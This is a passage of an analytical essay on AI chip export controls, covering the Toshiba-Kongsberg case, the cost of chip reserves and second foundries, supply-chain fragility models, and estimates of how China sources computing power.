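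The two orders brought Toshiba Machine about $28 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, where they made smoother, quieter propellers for submarines. Soviet submarines became harder to track, but estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, so nobody knows how large it was.

Toshiba Machine had at first refused the business. It changed its mind after learning that French companies were breaching the embargo by selling the Soviets similar machines, according to Lind and Mastanduno.

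The breach took years to detect. The first machines were running by the end of 1983, but American officials did not raise the matter with Japan until 1986. Japan denied the breach several times and admitted it only in mid-1987, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's memoir. Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to Communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. A wider Norwegian inquiry found that several other Western companies had also been helping the Soviets (Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*).

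### Did the embargo cause the Soviet lag?

Historians disagree about how much CoCom slowed Soviet military progress. Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that it was "probably" an important constraint. Euromaidan Press' *Export controls need Cold War-style overhaul to stop weapons tech flow* (2025) describes an article by Olena Tregub and Marc DeVore that makes a stronger claim. They argue that CoCom kept the Soviet Union from getting the best electronics in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the resulting gap helped persuade Moscow to accept arms control.

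Lind and Mastanduno put most of the blame on the Soviet economy, where managers had production quotas to meet and gained little by trying anything new. The Pentagon calculated that theft and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade, which suggests that a lot of technology got past the embargo.

The record of a factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, supports their view. A Japanese company built the factory to make plated-wire memory and handed it over in 1976 with full documentation. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, about 4 percent of capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals. Meanwhile, the Japanese company had stopped making that kind of memory.

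Stolen knowledge did have some value. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied reports from East German informants in the West between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the gain came from a few very good reports.

### What carries over to AI chips

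Both embargoes did much more to limit how much technology the Soviets and Russia could get than to cut them off from it. The CIA thought the Soviets had enough computers for their most important military and civilian projects, while other users went short, and Russia can still build missiles. This kind of shortage hurts AI developers more, because a lab with a tenth of the chips can run far fewer experiments and serve far fewer customers.

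Russia also had a large neighbour willing to sell. China can't expect similar help with AI chips, since no country outside the American alliance makes better ones than Huawei.

But China is much better placed to make its own technology than the Soviet Union was. Its companies took foreign solar and battery technology, improved it and came to dominate world markets. They compete for customers rather than filling quotas, and they can hire experienced engineers from abroad, which Soviet factories could hardly do.

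China's market gives it leverage over suppliers too. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Toshiba Machine broke CoCom's rules for $28 million, and recent Chinese orders for one model of Nvidia workstation card were worth more than a thousand times as much.

AI chips become outdated much faster than milling machines. The machines in Leningrad could cut the same quiet propellers for decades, so one breach of the embargo did lasting harm. Nvidia's newest chip does about 28 times as many 8-bit operations a second as the A100 did in 2020. A smuggler therefore has to keep delivering newer chips, which gives investigators more chances to detect the smuggling.

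Chipmaking equipment, such as SMIC's older ASML machines, stays useful much longer, as Toshiba's machines did. If a supplier secretly sent SMIC a few extreme ultraviolet machines and someone to maintain them, the effect could last far longer than that of a diverted shipment of processors.

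## What do spare capacity and duplication cost?

AI chips become outdated so quickly that keeping spare ones is expensive. A buyer who wants protection against a cutoff can also pay for a second factory, a smuggler's markup or the extra electricity that weaker chips need. How much protection any of these provides depends on whether the supply routes are likely to close at the same time.

### The chance of losing every route

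Suppose a developer has three supply routes, each with a 30 percent chance of closing in a given year. If they close independently of one another, the chance of losing all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent.

Now add a 10 percent chance of one event that closes all three, such as a new law. As with American labs whose chip designers all rely on TSMC, the shared risk then outweighs the separate ones:

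0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 12.4 percent.

The table compares some ways to reduce that risk.

| Change | Chance of losing every route |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Add a fourth route that the same event would close | 10.7% |
| Halve each route's own risk, to 15% | 10.3% |
| Halve the risk of the shared event, to 5% | 7.6% |
| Add a fourth route that the event can't close | 3.7% |
| Remove the shared event | 2.7% |

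If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, an American rule that cut off that supply would also cut off a second data centre in Thailand, but it couldn't cut off Huawei's chips. A company can also reduce a dependence that its supply routes share without adding another route. TSMC has begun asking its suppliers about machines with fewer rare-earth parts, which would reduce its exposure to Chinese export restrictions, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

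More routes also mean more frequent small losses. With three independent routes, the chance that at least one closes is 66 percent. The other two can fill the gap only if they have surge capacity, which is kept idle or lightly used so that output can rise quickly. To survive the loss of any one route, a developer needs a total of twice its normal capacity with two routes, 1.5 times with three, and 1.33 times with four.

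These probabilities are invented, because nobody can measure the yearly chance of a blockade or a new licence rule, but the ranking in the table stays the same across a wide range of values.

### When a reserve pays

A reserve is worth holding if the loss it can be expected to prevent in a year is greater than its yearly cost:

yearly chance of a cutoff × monthly loss × months covered > yearly cost of holding the reserve.

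This assumes at most one cutoff a year, and that the reserve survives the cutoff and prevents the whole loss while it lasts.

A stock of gallium passes this test easily. Five years of American supply would cost about $100 million. If that money could earn 10 percent elsewhere, holding the stock costs $10 million a year. With a 10 percent chance of a 12-month cutoff, holding it is worthwhile if the whole country would otherwise lose more than $8.3 million a month.

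AI chips are far more expensive to hold. Epoch AI modelled a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of Nvidia GB200 servers and put its total cost at $8.5 billion a year, most of it for the servers. Epoch AI spreads the servers' purchase price over their useful life and adds the cost of capital, so every $100 of servers costs about $24 a year, compared with $13 for every $100 of building.

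Switching the chips off saves little. The model assumes that the servers draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other losses add 14 percent, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly bill is then

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million,

or about 7 percent of the total. The owner still has to pay for the other 93 percent.

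A gigawatt powers roughly 550,000 of these chips, since a rack of 72 draws about 130 kilowatts. A reserve of 10,000 chips would therefore cost about $155 million a year if they are running and $144 million if they are switched off. The table shows the monthly loss at which a reserve that covers six months becomes worth holding.

| Assumption | Yearly cost of 10,000 idle chips | Monthly loss needed at a 10% yearly risk | Monthly loss needed at a 30% yearly risk |
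|---|---|---|---|
| Servers last seven years | $117 million | $195 million | $65 million |
| Epoch AI's standard case | $144 million | $240 million | $80 million |
| Servers last three years | $226 million | $377 million | $126 million |
| Owner could have rented the chips out | $581 million | $968 million | $323 million |

The last row counts the income that the owner gives up. In late November 2026 the similar B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, 10,000 chips used 71 percent of the time would bring in $592 million a year, less $11 million for electricity. This estimate is probably too high, because a large customer on a long contract would pay less, but the owner would still give up far more than $144 million.

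At the same price, renting 10,000 B200s around the clock costs about $70 million a month. A company that can count on renting replacements can't lose much more than that, so at a 10 percent risk it should hold no idle chips and wait to rent until it needs them. A reserve makes sense for a company that could not rent because the law forbids it or everyone else needs chips in the same month.

How long a chip stays useful is disputed. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that an old chip is worth almost nothing once it costs more to power and cool than it earns, and doubts that rental prices showed strong demand for older chips. But in 2026 rents rose even for the six-year-old A100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Strong demand keeps chips useful for longer, but it also increases the income lost by leaving them idle.

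### Keeping the reserve busy

An owner can avoid most of this cost by giving the spare chips work that can stop at short notice. Cloud companies sell such capacity at a discount and take it back when a full-price customer wants it. The customer's program has to save its progress regularly so it can resume later. This arrangement suits experiments and generating synthetic training data, but not a chatbot that people are using.

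Discounts for interruptible use vary a great deal. Verda, a cloud company, charges $9.32 an hour for a B200 and half that if it may interrupt the work. Spare chips rented out at the lower price 71 percent of the time would earn $290 million a year per 10,000, well above their $155 million cost. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists interruptible B200s from $0.99 an hour, against $8.50 for normal use. At $0.99, rent would cover only about 40 percent of the chips' cost. Nebius may change these prices every 15 minutes, so an owner can't plan on either figure.

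A reserved contract, in which the customer books cloud capacity for months or years, guarantees access but is poorly suited to backup that sits idle, because the customer pays for every hour, used or not. Verda takes 8 percent off for a one-year commitment and 25 percent off for two years, so the two-year contract is cheaper than paying by the hour only if the customer uses the chips more than 75 percent of the time. At list prices, 10,000 B200s on the two-year contract would cost $612 million a year. A company that reserves capacity as backup needs interruptible work of its own to fill the spare hours.

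Renting only after the cutoff is cheapest, provided capacity is available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by April 2026 cloud companies had sold all the new capacity due to open before August or September. Nebius raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Both happened under ordinary demand, whereas a halt at TSMC would send every large buyer to the same few sellers.

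AI labs can also use their research chips as a reserve. Suppose a lab uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers, and then loses 30 percent of the total. If it moves chips from research to service, customers notice nothing, but research shrinks by 60 percent. The lab spends nothing on this protection in advance, but using it delays the next model. A bank or hospital that only uses finished models lacks this reserve because it has no AI research to pause.

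### The price of a second TSMC

Estimates of the cost of making chips in Arizona differ widely because they measure different things. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said building a factory in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026). The research firm TechInsights found that processing a wafer in Arizona costs less than 10 percent more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*. Both figures can be right because machines account for most of a chip factory's cost and sell for about the same price everywhere. A Morningstar analyst estimated that American-made chips cost 20 to 50 percent more, depending partly on subsidies and tax credits, in a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *Trumps push for American-made AI chips hits TSMCs margins*.

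Even if processor dies cost 50 percent more, the price of an AI chip would rise by a much smaller percentage. HBM makes up 63 percent of component costs, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so the dies account for at most 37 percent. Dies that cost 20 to 50 percent more would raise component costs by no more than 7 to 19 percent.

TSMC's shareholders pay part of the cost of its foreign factories. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Huang said that the factories would lower gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later. On that quarter's revenue of $40.2 billion, a reduction of 2 to 3 points is $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. CNBC cites a Nikkei report that TSMC will also raise customers' prices by up to 10 percent in 2027, and an analyst at the research firm Gartner expects clients to absorb much of the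 extra cost. American taxpayers have contributed $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans, according to The Economist's *Why Trump’s MAGA AI ambitions will be still tied to Taiwan*.

A duplicate factory can still make money when demand is high. TrendForce reported that TSMC recorded about NT$14.6 billion (roughly $460 million) in income from its American factory in the second quarter of 2026. The factory earns this because it is busy, so it is a second source of chips but not surge capacity. TSMC can convert some 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work, but it does so in Taiwan, where a blockade would stop both kinds of production. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Most of the duplication is also still in Taiwan, which has 13 of the nearly 20 plants TSMC is developing, according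 to Observer.

### What China pays

The Chinese state pays for much of the country's second supply chain through its national chip funds. It set up the third in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), after two earlier funds of about 139 billion and 204 billion yuan. The finance ministry is the third fund's largest shareholder, and big state-owned banks put in much of the rest. These sums overstate the cost, because the funds buy shares in chip companies and may get the money back. They are also small for the task, since TSMC alone plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, more than the third fund's total.

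Companies that buy smuggled chips often pay a premium of 50 to 100 percent, though it can be lower. In one deal that Epoch AI recorded, buyers paid $230 million for chips worth about $180 million, a premium of 28 percent. The premium is higher for memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) can cost several times the normal price through unofficial channels, according to The Standard, and Chinese chip designers have passed some of this cost on to their customers.

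High prices inside China make an idle reserve there even harder to justify. In September 2026 one seller asked 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server that rented for at most 85,000 yuan a month in the Yangtze River Delta, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. The buyer would need at least 40 months of rent to recover the purchase price, excluding power costs. SMM warns that a single quote is weak evidence about the market. If this one is typical, buyers must either expect rents to rise or be paying extra to own a machine that nobody can take back.

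Chinese chips also need more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses about 2.3 times as much power per unit of 16-bit computing as Nvidia's GB200 rack. A Chinese operator would therefore need 2.3 gigawatts to match Epoch AI's one-gigawatt cluster, which would add about $770 million to the yearly bill at the American electricity price. The larger site would also cost more to build. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts Chinese construction costs at $6 million per megawatt, so the additional 1.3 gigawatts would cost $7.8 billion, or about $1 billion a year over the life of the building. The extra electricity and construction together would add about a fifth to the Nvidia cluster's yearly cost of $8.5 billion.

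The data centre's owner pays the power bill at first. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. Local budgets therefore bear part of the cost.

### Do firms buy too little protection or too much?

A company decides how much backup to buy based on its own profits. Its choice also affects its customers and rivals, so it may buy too much or too little for the economy as a whole.

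*Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) models firms that each need one specially made input. A firm can buy it at home, where supply is safer but more expensive, or abroad. It can also pay a fixed cost for a second supplier and buy from both countries. Any supplier can fail on its own, and a wider shock can cut off supply from a whole country. The main assumption is that these failures are independent.

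In one of the paper's simulations, each country stays open 90 percent of the time and each supplier relationship works 70 percent of the time. A firm with one supplier can produce 63 percent of the time, while a firm with one supplier in each country can produce 86 percent of the time.

Firms may buy too little of this protection because they can't charge customers for all the benefit of a product staying available. Or they may buy too much because some of the profit comes at the expense of rivals. If a cutoff stops OpenAI's supply but not Anthropic's, Anthropic gains a lot by winning customers from OpenAI, but part of that gain is just a transfer from OpenAI.

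Which effect is larger depends on how customers respond to prices. If customers are equally sensitive at every price, the two effects cancel out. But firms still charge more than their products cost to make, so people buy too little. A government that can't subsidise the products directly should then subsidise second suppliers. If customers become more sensitive as prices rise, firms may diversify too much, and a tax on diversification can be better. The government may even want to encourage buying from the riskier country, because when most firms rely on safer suppliers at home, few are left to compete if those suppliers fail.

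The model fits AI chips poorly in three ways. First, it assumes that shocks hit each country independently. Grossman and colleagues say this only simplifies the mathematics, but it matters a great deal to a buyer whose two routes both depend on TSMC or both fall under American law. If one event closed both countries 10 percent of the time, the firm with two suppliers could produce 82 percent of the time instead of 86. Second, the model lets a firm buy as much as it likes from any supplier that still works, but TSMC's factories are full. Third, the model's shocks don't depend on what buyers do, whereas BIS restricted rented chips because Chinese companies were using so many of them.

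### Networks on a precipice

A chip buyer also depends on its suppliers' suppliers. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) models long supply chains in which each firm needs several specialized inputs. In the model, a firm can produce only if, for each input, it has at least one working link to a supplier that can itself produce. Each link has the same probability of working, independent of the others.

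Take a chain of ten stages in which each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. If a share *r* of the firms at one stage can produce and each link works with probability *x*, the share at the next stage is

(1 − (1 − x × r)²)².

Starting with r = 1 and applying this ten times gives the results in the table.

| Chance that each link works | Share of final producers that can operate |
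|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 85% | 87% |
| 80% | 42% |
| 75% | Almost none |

Elliott and colleagues call this sudden drop a precipice. A problem that makes every link slightly less reliable, such as tighter credit or slower customs checks, can stop most production even though every firm has a backup. If each firm needed only one special input, 89 percent of the final producers could still operate when links worked 75 percent of the time.

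Firms can pay to make their supply links more reliable, but they tend to spend too little because they ignore the benefit to everyone further down the chain. For a range of costs and profits, their choices leave the whole network so fragile that a small shock could make production collapse. A planner who cared about total output would never leave it in that state. The paper also finds that when one product becomes fragile, every product that depends on it does too. HBM could plausibly make AI chips fragile in this way, however many chip designers a lab buys from.

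The model may understate the danger because it has a very large number of small firms, none of them essential, while the real chain depends on ASML and TSMC. Links in the model also fail at random, but a government that wants to stop production will choose the link that is hardest to replace.

Neither model fully explains why American labs have several chip designers and several clouds but only one main foundry. By Grossman and colleagues' reasoning, a lab that could still get chips during a blockade of Taiwan would make enormous profits, so it should want to prepare. It may not do so because it expects the government to ration chips and limit those profits, but cost is a simpler explanation. In the model, a firm can add a supplier for a fixed fee, and a lab can do roughly that with AMD or Google by having its engineers adapt its software. A second source for the foundry's work costs tens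 of billions of dollars and takes years, and any lab that paid for one alone would also protect its competitors.

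## How long can controls hold when several routes are open?

A Chinese developer can use several routes at once. In 2026 ByteDance received licensed H200s, ordered Huawei chips and rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia. When the US government closes a route, the damage depends on how much computing power the route supplied and how much of that its users can replace from elsewhere.

### Two ways of counting

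ChinaTalk's count from April 2026 gives a central estimate for each of the four routes.

| Route | H100e | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 37% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |

The total came to about 2.8 million H100e, an eighth of the world total, though it could be from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Huawei accounted for more than three quarters of the domestically made computing power. Nine smaller designers supplied the rest, led by Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, with about 70,000 H100e.

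In its companion article, ChinaTalk worked backwards from what people in China use AI for. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and similar work would keep about 237,000 H100s running around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so the country needs more of them than that. Training takes another 128,000. ChinaTalk then assumed that only a fifth of all the chips in China are in use, because many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation:

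(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

The two totals are almost identical, but the second depends heavily on the last assumption. It doubles to 5.6 million if we assume 10 percent and falls to 1.9 million if we assume 30 percent.

There is also a problem with the division. ChinaTalk defines the 20 percent as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, but the number it divides already includes idle chips. Averaged over a year, training keeps only about 34,000 chips running. Dividing just the running chips by 20 percent gives

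(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million.

So the match may well be a coincidence, as ChinaTalk itself allows. The supply count is the better of the two.

An industry estimate is of the same order of magnitude. The research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect China's AI computing power to reach 2,576.5 exaflops in 2026, up 88 percent in a year, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals the computing power of about 2.6 million H100s. It probably excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

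### Larger totals, similar rentals

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates a higher total for 2026, 4.6 million H100e, and expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Rented capacity would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites consistent IFP figures, with rented capacity making up about a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Hindustan Times also reports IFP's figure for smuggling, which is 7 percent by the end of 2027.

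IFP also expected about 65 percent of the 2027 total to come from American-designed chips. If all the rented and smuggled chips are American designs, the rest of the total divides as follows.

| Source, end of 2027 | Share | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 32% | 2.8 million |
| Smuggled | 7% | 0.6 million |
| Other American chips | 26% | 2.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 35% | 3.1 million |

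IFP made this forecast before BIS restricted rentals in November. Renting would have supplied 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that China was expected to add in 2027, so the rule threatens its growth even more than its current capacity.

In a newer ChinaTalk model, from late November, renting is only a fifth of the total (ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*). All three estimates of rented capacity in 2026 are between 1 million and 1.2 million H100e, so the shares differ because the totals do. A fifth implies a total of nearly 6 million, twice ChinaTalk's April figure.

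Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips supply a third of China's computing power, while ChinaTalk estimates 16 percent. Epoch AI's total seems to leave out rented chips, and excluding them from ChinaTalk's total would raise its estimate to 25 percent.

Renting matters more for training the best models. Rented chips are newer and sit in larger clusters than most Chinese ones, and ChinaTalk estimates that they supply a third of the capacity suitable for that work. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs, which could only have rented the chips or smuggled them in.

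### What closing one route achieves

Suppose renting supplies a share *s* of China's computing power, the rule stops a share *e* of it, and the customers replace a share *m* of what they lose. Then

net loss = s × e × (1 − m).

If renting supplies 33 percent, the rule stops all of it, and customers replace 40 percent of what they lose, China loses 0.33 × 0.6, or about 20 percent. The table shows how quickly the loss shrinks when enforcement is weaker or replacement is easier.

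| Share of rentals stopped | Nothing replaced | 40% replaced | 70% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| 30% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

Replacing 40 percent would be hard. On IFP's figures for 2027, customers would have to find 1.1 million H100e. Smugglers would need to nearly triple their deliveries to fill that gap, and Huawei is short of memory. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would cover more than half the gap, but only if Beijing let them in and Nvidia agreed to sell them.

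The share that the rule stops is harder to guess. ChinaTalk breaks it into three parts: how many rentals the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants, and how many customers get around it. If the rule covers 90 percent, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and a fifth of the rest leaks through, the rule stops

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 58 percent.

The exemption for recommender systems could lower this a lot. DayOne runs the two largest data centres in Johor that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants, and 69 percent of its revenue comes from one customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS accepts that most of the chips there are used only to rank videos, much of the largest cluster falls outside the rule.

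Closing two routes together reduces supply by more than the two separate closures combined, because users of one route often turn to the other. Suppose renting provides 33 percent of China's supply and smuggling 7 percent, and users can replace 40 percent of what they lose if only one route closes. China then loses about 20 percent of its supply if renting closes, or about 4 percent if smuggling closes. If both close and users can replace only 20 percent of what they lose, China loses 32 percent.

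A loss can also be expressed as a delay. If computing power grows *g*-fold a year and a control removes a share *L*, China reaches any given level later by

12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − L)) ÷ ln g months.

IFP's totals imply growth of about 1.9-fold a year, so a 20 percent loss would cause a delay of about four months. In ChinaTalk's model, which counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, each 10 percentage points of rentals that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. BIS would therefore have to stop slightly more than half of those rentals to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

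### A forecast that Beijing upset

Licensed imports test how well anyone can predict these routes. One forecaster expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. Licensed H200s would make up about 60 percent of the total, Huawei's chips about 25 percent, and illegal supply the rest. The H200 share is roughly 440,000 chips when converted using 8-bit speeds.

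The US government approved about twice that many, but in November most of the chips were still in storage in Hong Kong. Without any H200s, the forecast would drop to 128,000 B300-equivalents, below the low end of its range.

The forecaster's total may still turn out about right. If Epoch AI's estimate is correct, Huawei's expected output equals about 380,000 B300-equivalents, nearly five times what the forecaster allowed for. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Buyers who couldn't get H200s found other chips within a year, though most were worse for training.

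An estimated total across several routes can be fairly reliable even when the forecast for each route is poor. This is a reason to distrust precise claims about how much China will lose if a particular route is closed.

### Stopped, delayed or more expensive

People who argue about whether controls work often have different goals in mind. A control can stop access, so that the target can't get the item at any price while it still matters. The controls on extreme ultraviolet machines come closest to this, since ASML has never delivered one to China. A control can also delay access to a capability, as the rule on rented chips probably does. Or it can raise the price, as with smuggled chips.

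A higher price also reduces how much a buyer with a fixed budget can buy. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If Alibaba had to pay double for every server, its annual budget would buy half as many. ByteDance can absorb a price rise more easily than a start-up can.

If a Chinese lab trains a model on smuggled Blackwells, the controls did not stop it from getting the chips, but they may still have delayed it or limited what it could afford.

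### The case that controls work

The best evidence on how long controls can hold is the gap in computing power. IFP estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI training as China. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States also makes about 50 times as much computing power each year. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output.

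Chinese models also trail American ones. Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. It may now be growing, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it could reach nine months. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47.

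Chinese companies themselves report shortages. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to someone familiar with its operations. Scarcity also makes it harder to prepare for the next cutoff. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a choice between improving models now and building resilience to sanctions. Engineers who spend months moving code to Huawei's chips, for example, have less time to work on the next model.

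Enforcement has made a visible difference in at least one place. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export chips. China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries, so smuggling probably fell by less.

Anthropic, which competes with the companies the controls hold back, calls the controls "incredibly successful", but the evidence for the gap in chip production does not rely on Anthropic's claim.

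### The case that they fail or backfire

Critics can use the same figures. If the United States has 16 times the computing power but leads by only six or seven months, the extra chips seem to make little difference.

Researchers estimate that China should be about 13 months behind on computing power alone, according to 80,000 Hours. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Spending on leading training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and better methods make each chip about 2.8 times as productive every year. Together they improve what a leading lab can do almost tenfold a year, so a 16-fold disadvantage is worth

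12 × ln 16 ÷ ln 9.9 ≈ 14.5 months.

IFP thinks distillation, or training on the answers of American models, closes roughly half the gap for Chinese labs and is worth as much to them as having four times as many chips. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* quotes a similar estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, that the lag could almost double without it. American labs now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Distillation lets a Chinese lab avoid much of that computing.

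Chan told Congress that Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models and on using AI in industry partly because they have limited computing power and capital. Efficient models are cheaper to run, which has helped them win customers abroad.

The other charge against controls is that they build up China's chip industry. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to Singh. It might not have tried Huawei's chips again after the trouble with its R2 model if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. Every lab that makes this switch finds faults in Huawei's software and gives Huawei experience that other customers can use.

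IFP replies that Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's sales. This is convincing for 2026 but may not hold in 2030, when Huawei could have spare chips and need customers for them. Beijing also set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, so it already wanted its own industry. The controls probably gave Chinese buyers a stronger reason to cooperate.

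Lost revenue is a weaker objection to export controls while chips are scarce. Amazon does not expect to have enough computing power to meet demand in 2026 or 2027, and another customer will usually buy a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China. If supply catches up with demand, each blocked sale will cost Nvidia more.

### What evidence would separate them?

Chinese AI models may lag for reasons other than a lack of chips, since Chinese labs also have less money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI) combined. Epoch AI's figures on the lag begin in 2023, after the first controls, so they can't be used to compare the lag before and after the controls began.

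Prices help to distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of money. The price of an H200 server in mainland China tripled in a year, which means that many buyers had money but couldn't find chips. If Chinese labs just couldn't afford more computing power, servers should cost about the same in Shenzhen as elsewhere. The two shortages also reinforce each other, since high prices use up capital faster.

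The November rule is a better test because it affects some labs more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres. If chips are the main constraint, these two companies' large new models should be delayed longer than those of labs that use chips in China.

Unfortunately, American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. Chan expects less distillation to slow the small updates between major releases, and a loss of rented chips to slow pretraining, the long first stage in which a new model learns from text. Researchers could therefore try to separate the two effects by comparing how late the small updates and the major releases are.

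It is unclear whether the rule caused the first reported delay. Zhipu expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, and Reuters reported on November 26 that it was behind schedule. Data centres that already served Chinese customers could continue until February, so the rule can hardly have caused a delay that began within days of it unless operators cut Zhipu off early. Some may have done so. Bloomberg found spare capacity in Asian data centres after the rule, according to Tom's Hardware, and Oracle had cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent before the rule.

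Showing that controls backfire would require evidence that Chinese companies buy fewer domestic chips whenever American ones are available. Huawei has so far sold everything it makes, so its sales can't show whether this happens.

### Why hubs give power

Two theories help explain how long a country can use this kind of pressure. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the first in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining a hub that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

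Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States searched SWIFT's records for signs of terrorist financing. In 2012, American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

Washington can use cloud computing to watch customers or to cut them off, but it can't watch a customer it has barred from renting. The United States also doesn't control every hub in the chip industry. Its power over TSMC and ASML depends on American parts in their supply chains and on the cooperation of other governments.

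### Why using that power weakens it

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger analyse the target's response in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). In their model, a powerful country makes demands and threatens to withhold inputs from anyone who refuses. Other governments anticipate this and tax or subsidise their own firms to push them towards safer suppliers, even though this makes production less efficient. Firms would not switch enough on their own, because each considers only its own costs and ignores the country's exposure to threats.

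Beijing's decision to hold back H200s that Chinese companies wanted fits the model well. In the model, though, when many countries turn away from the same supplier at once, they lose more from fragmented trade than they gain in security.

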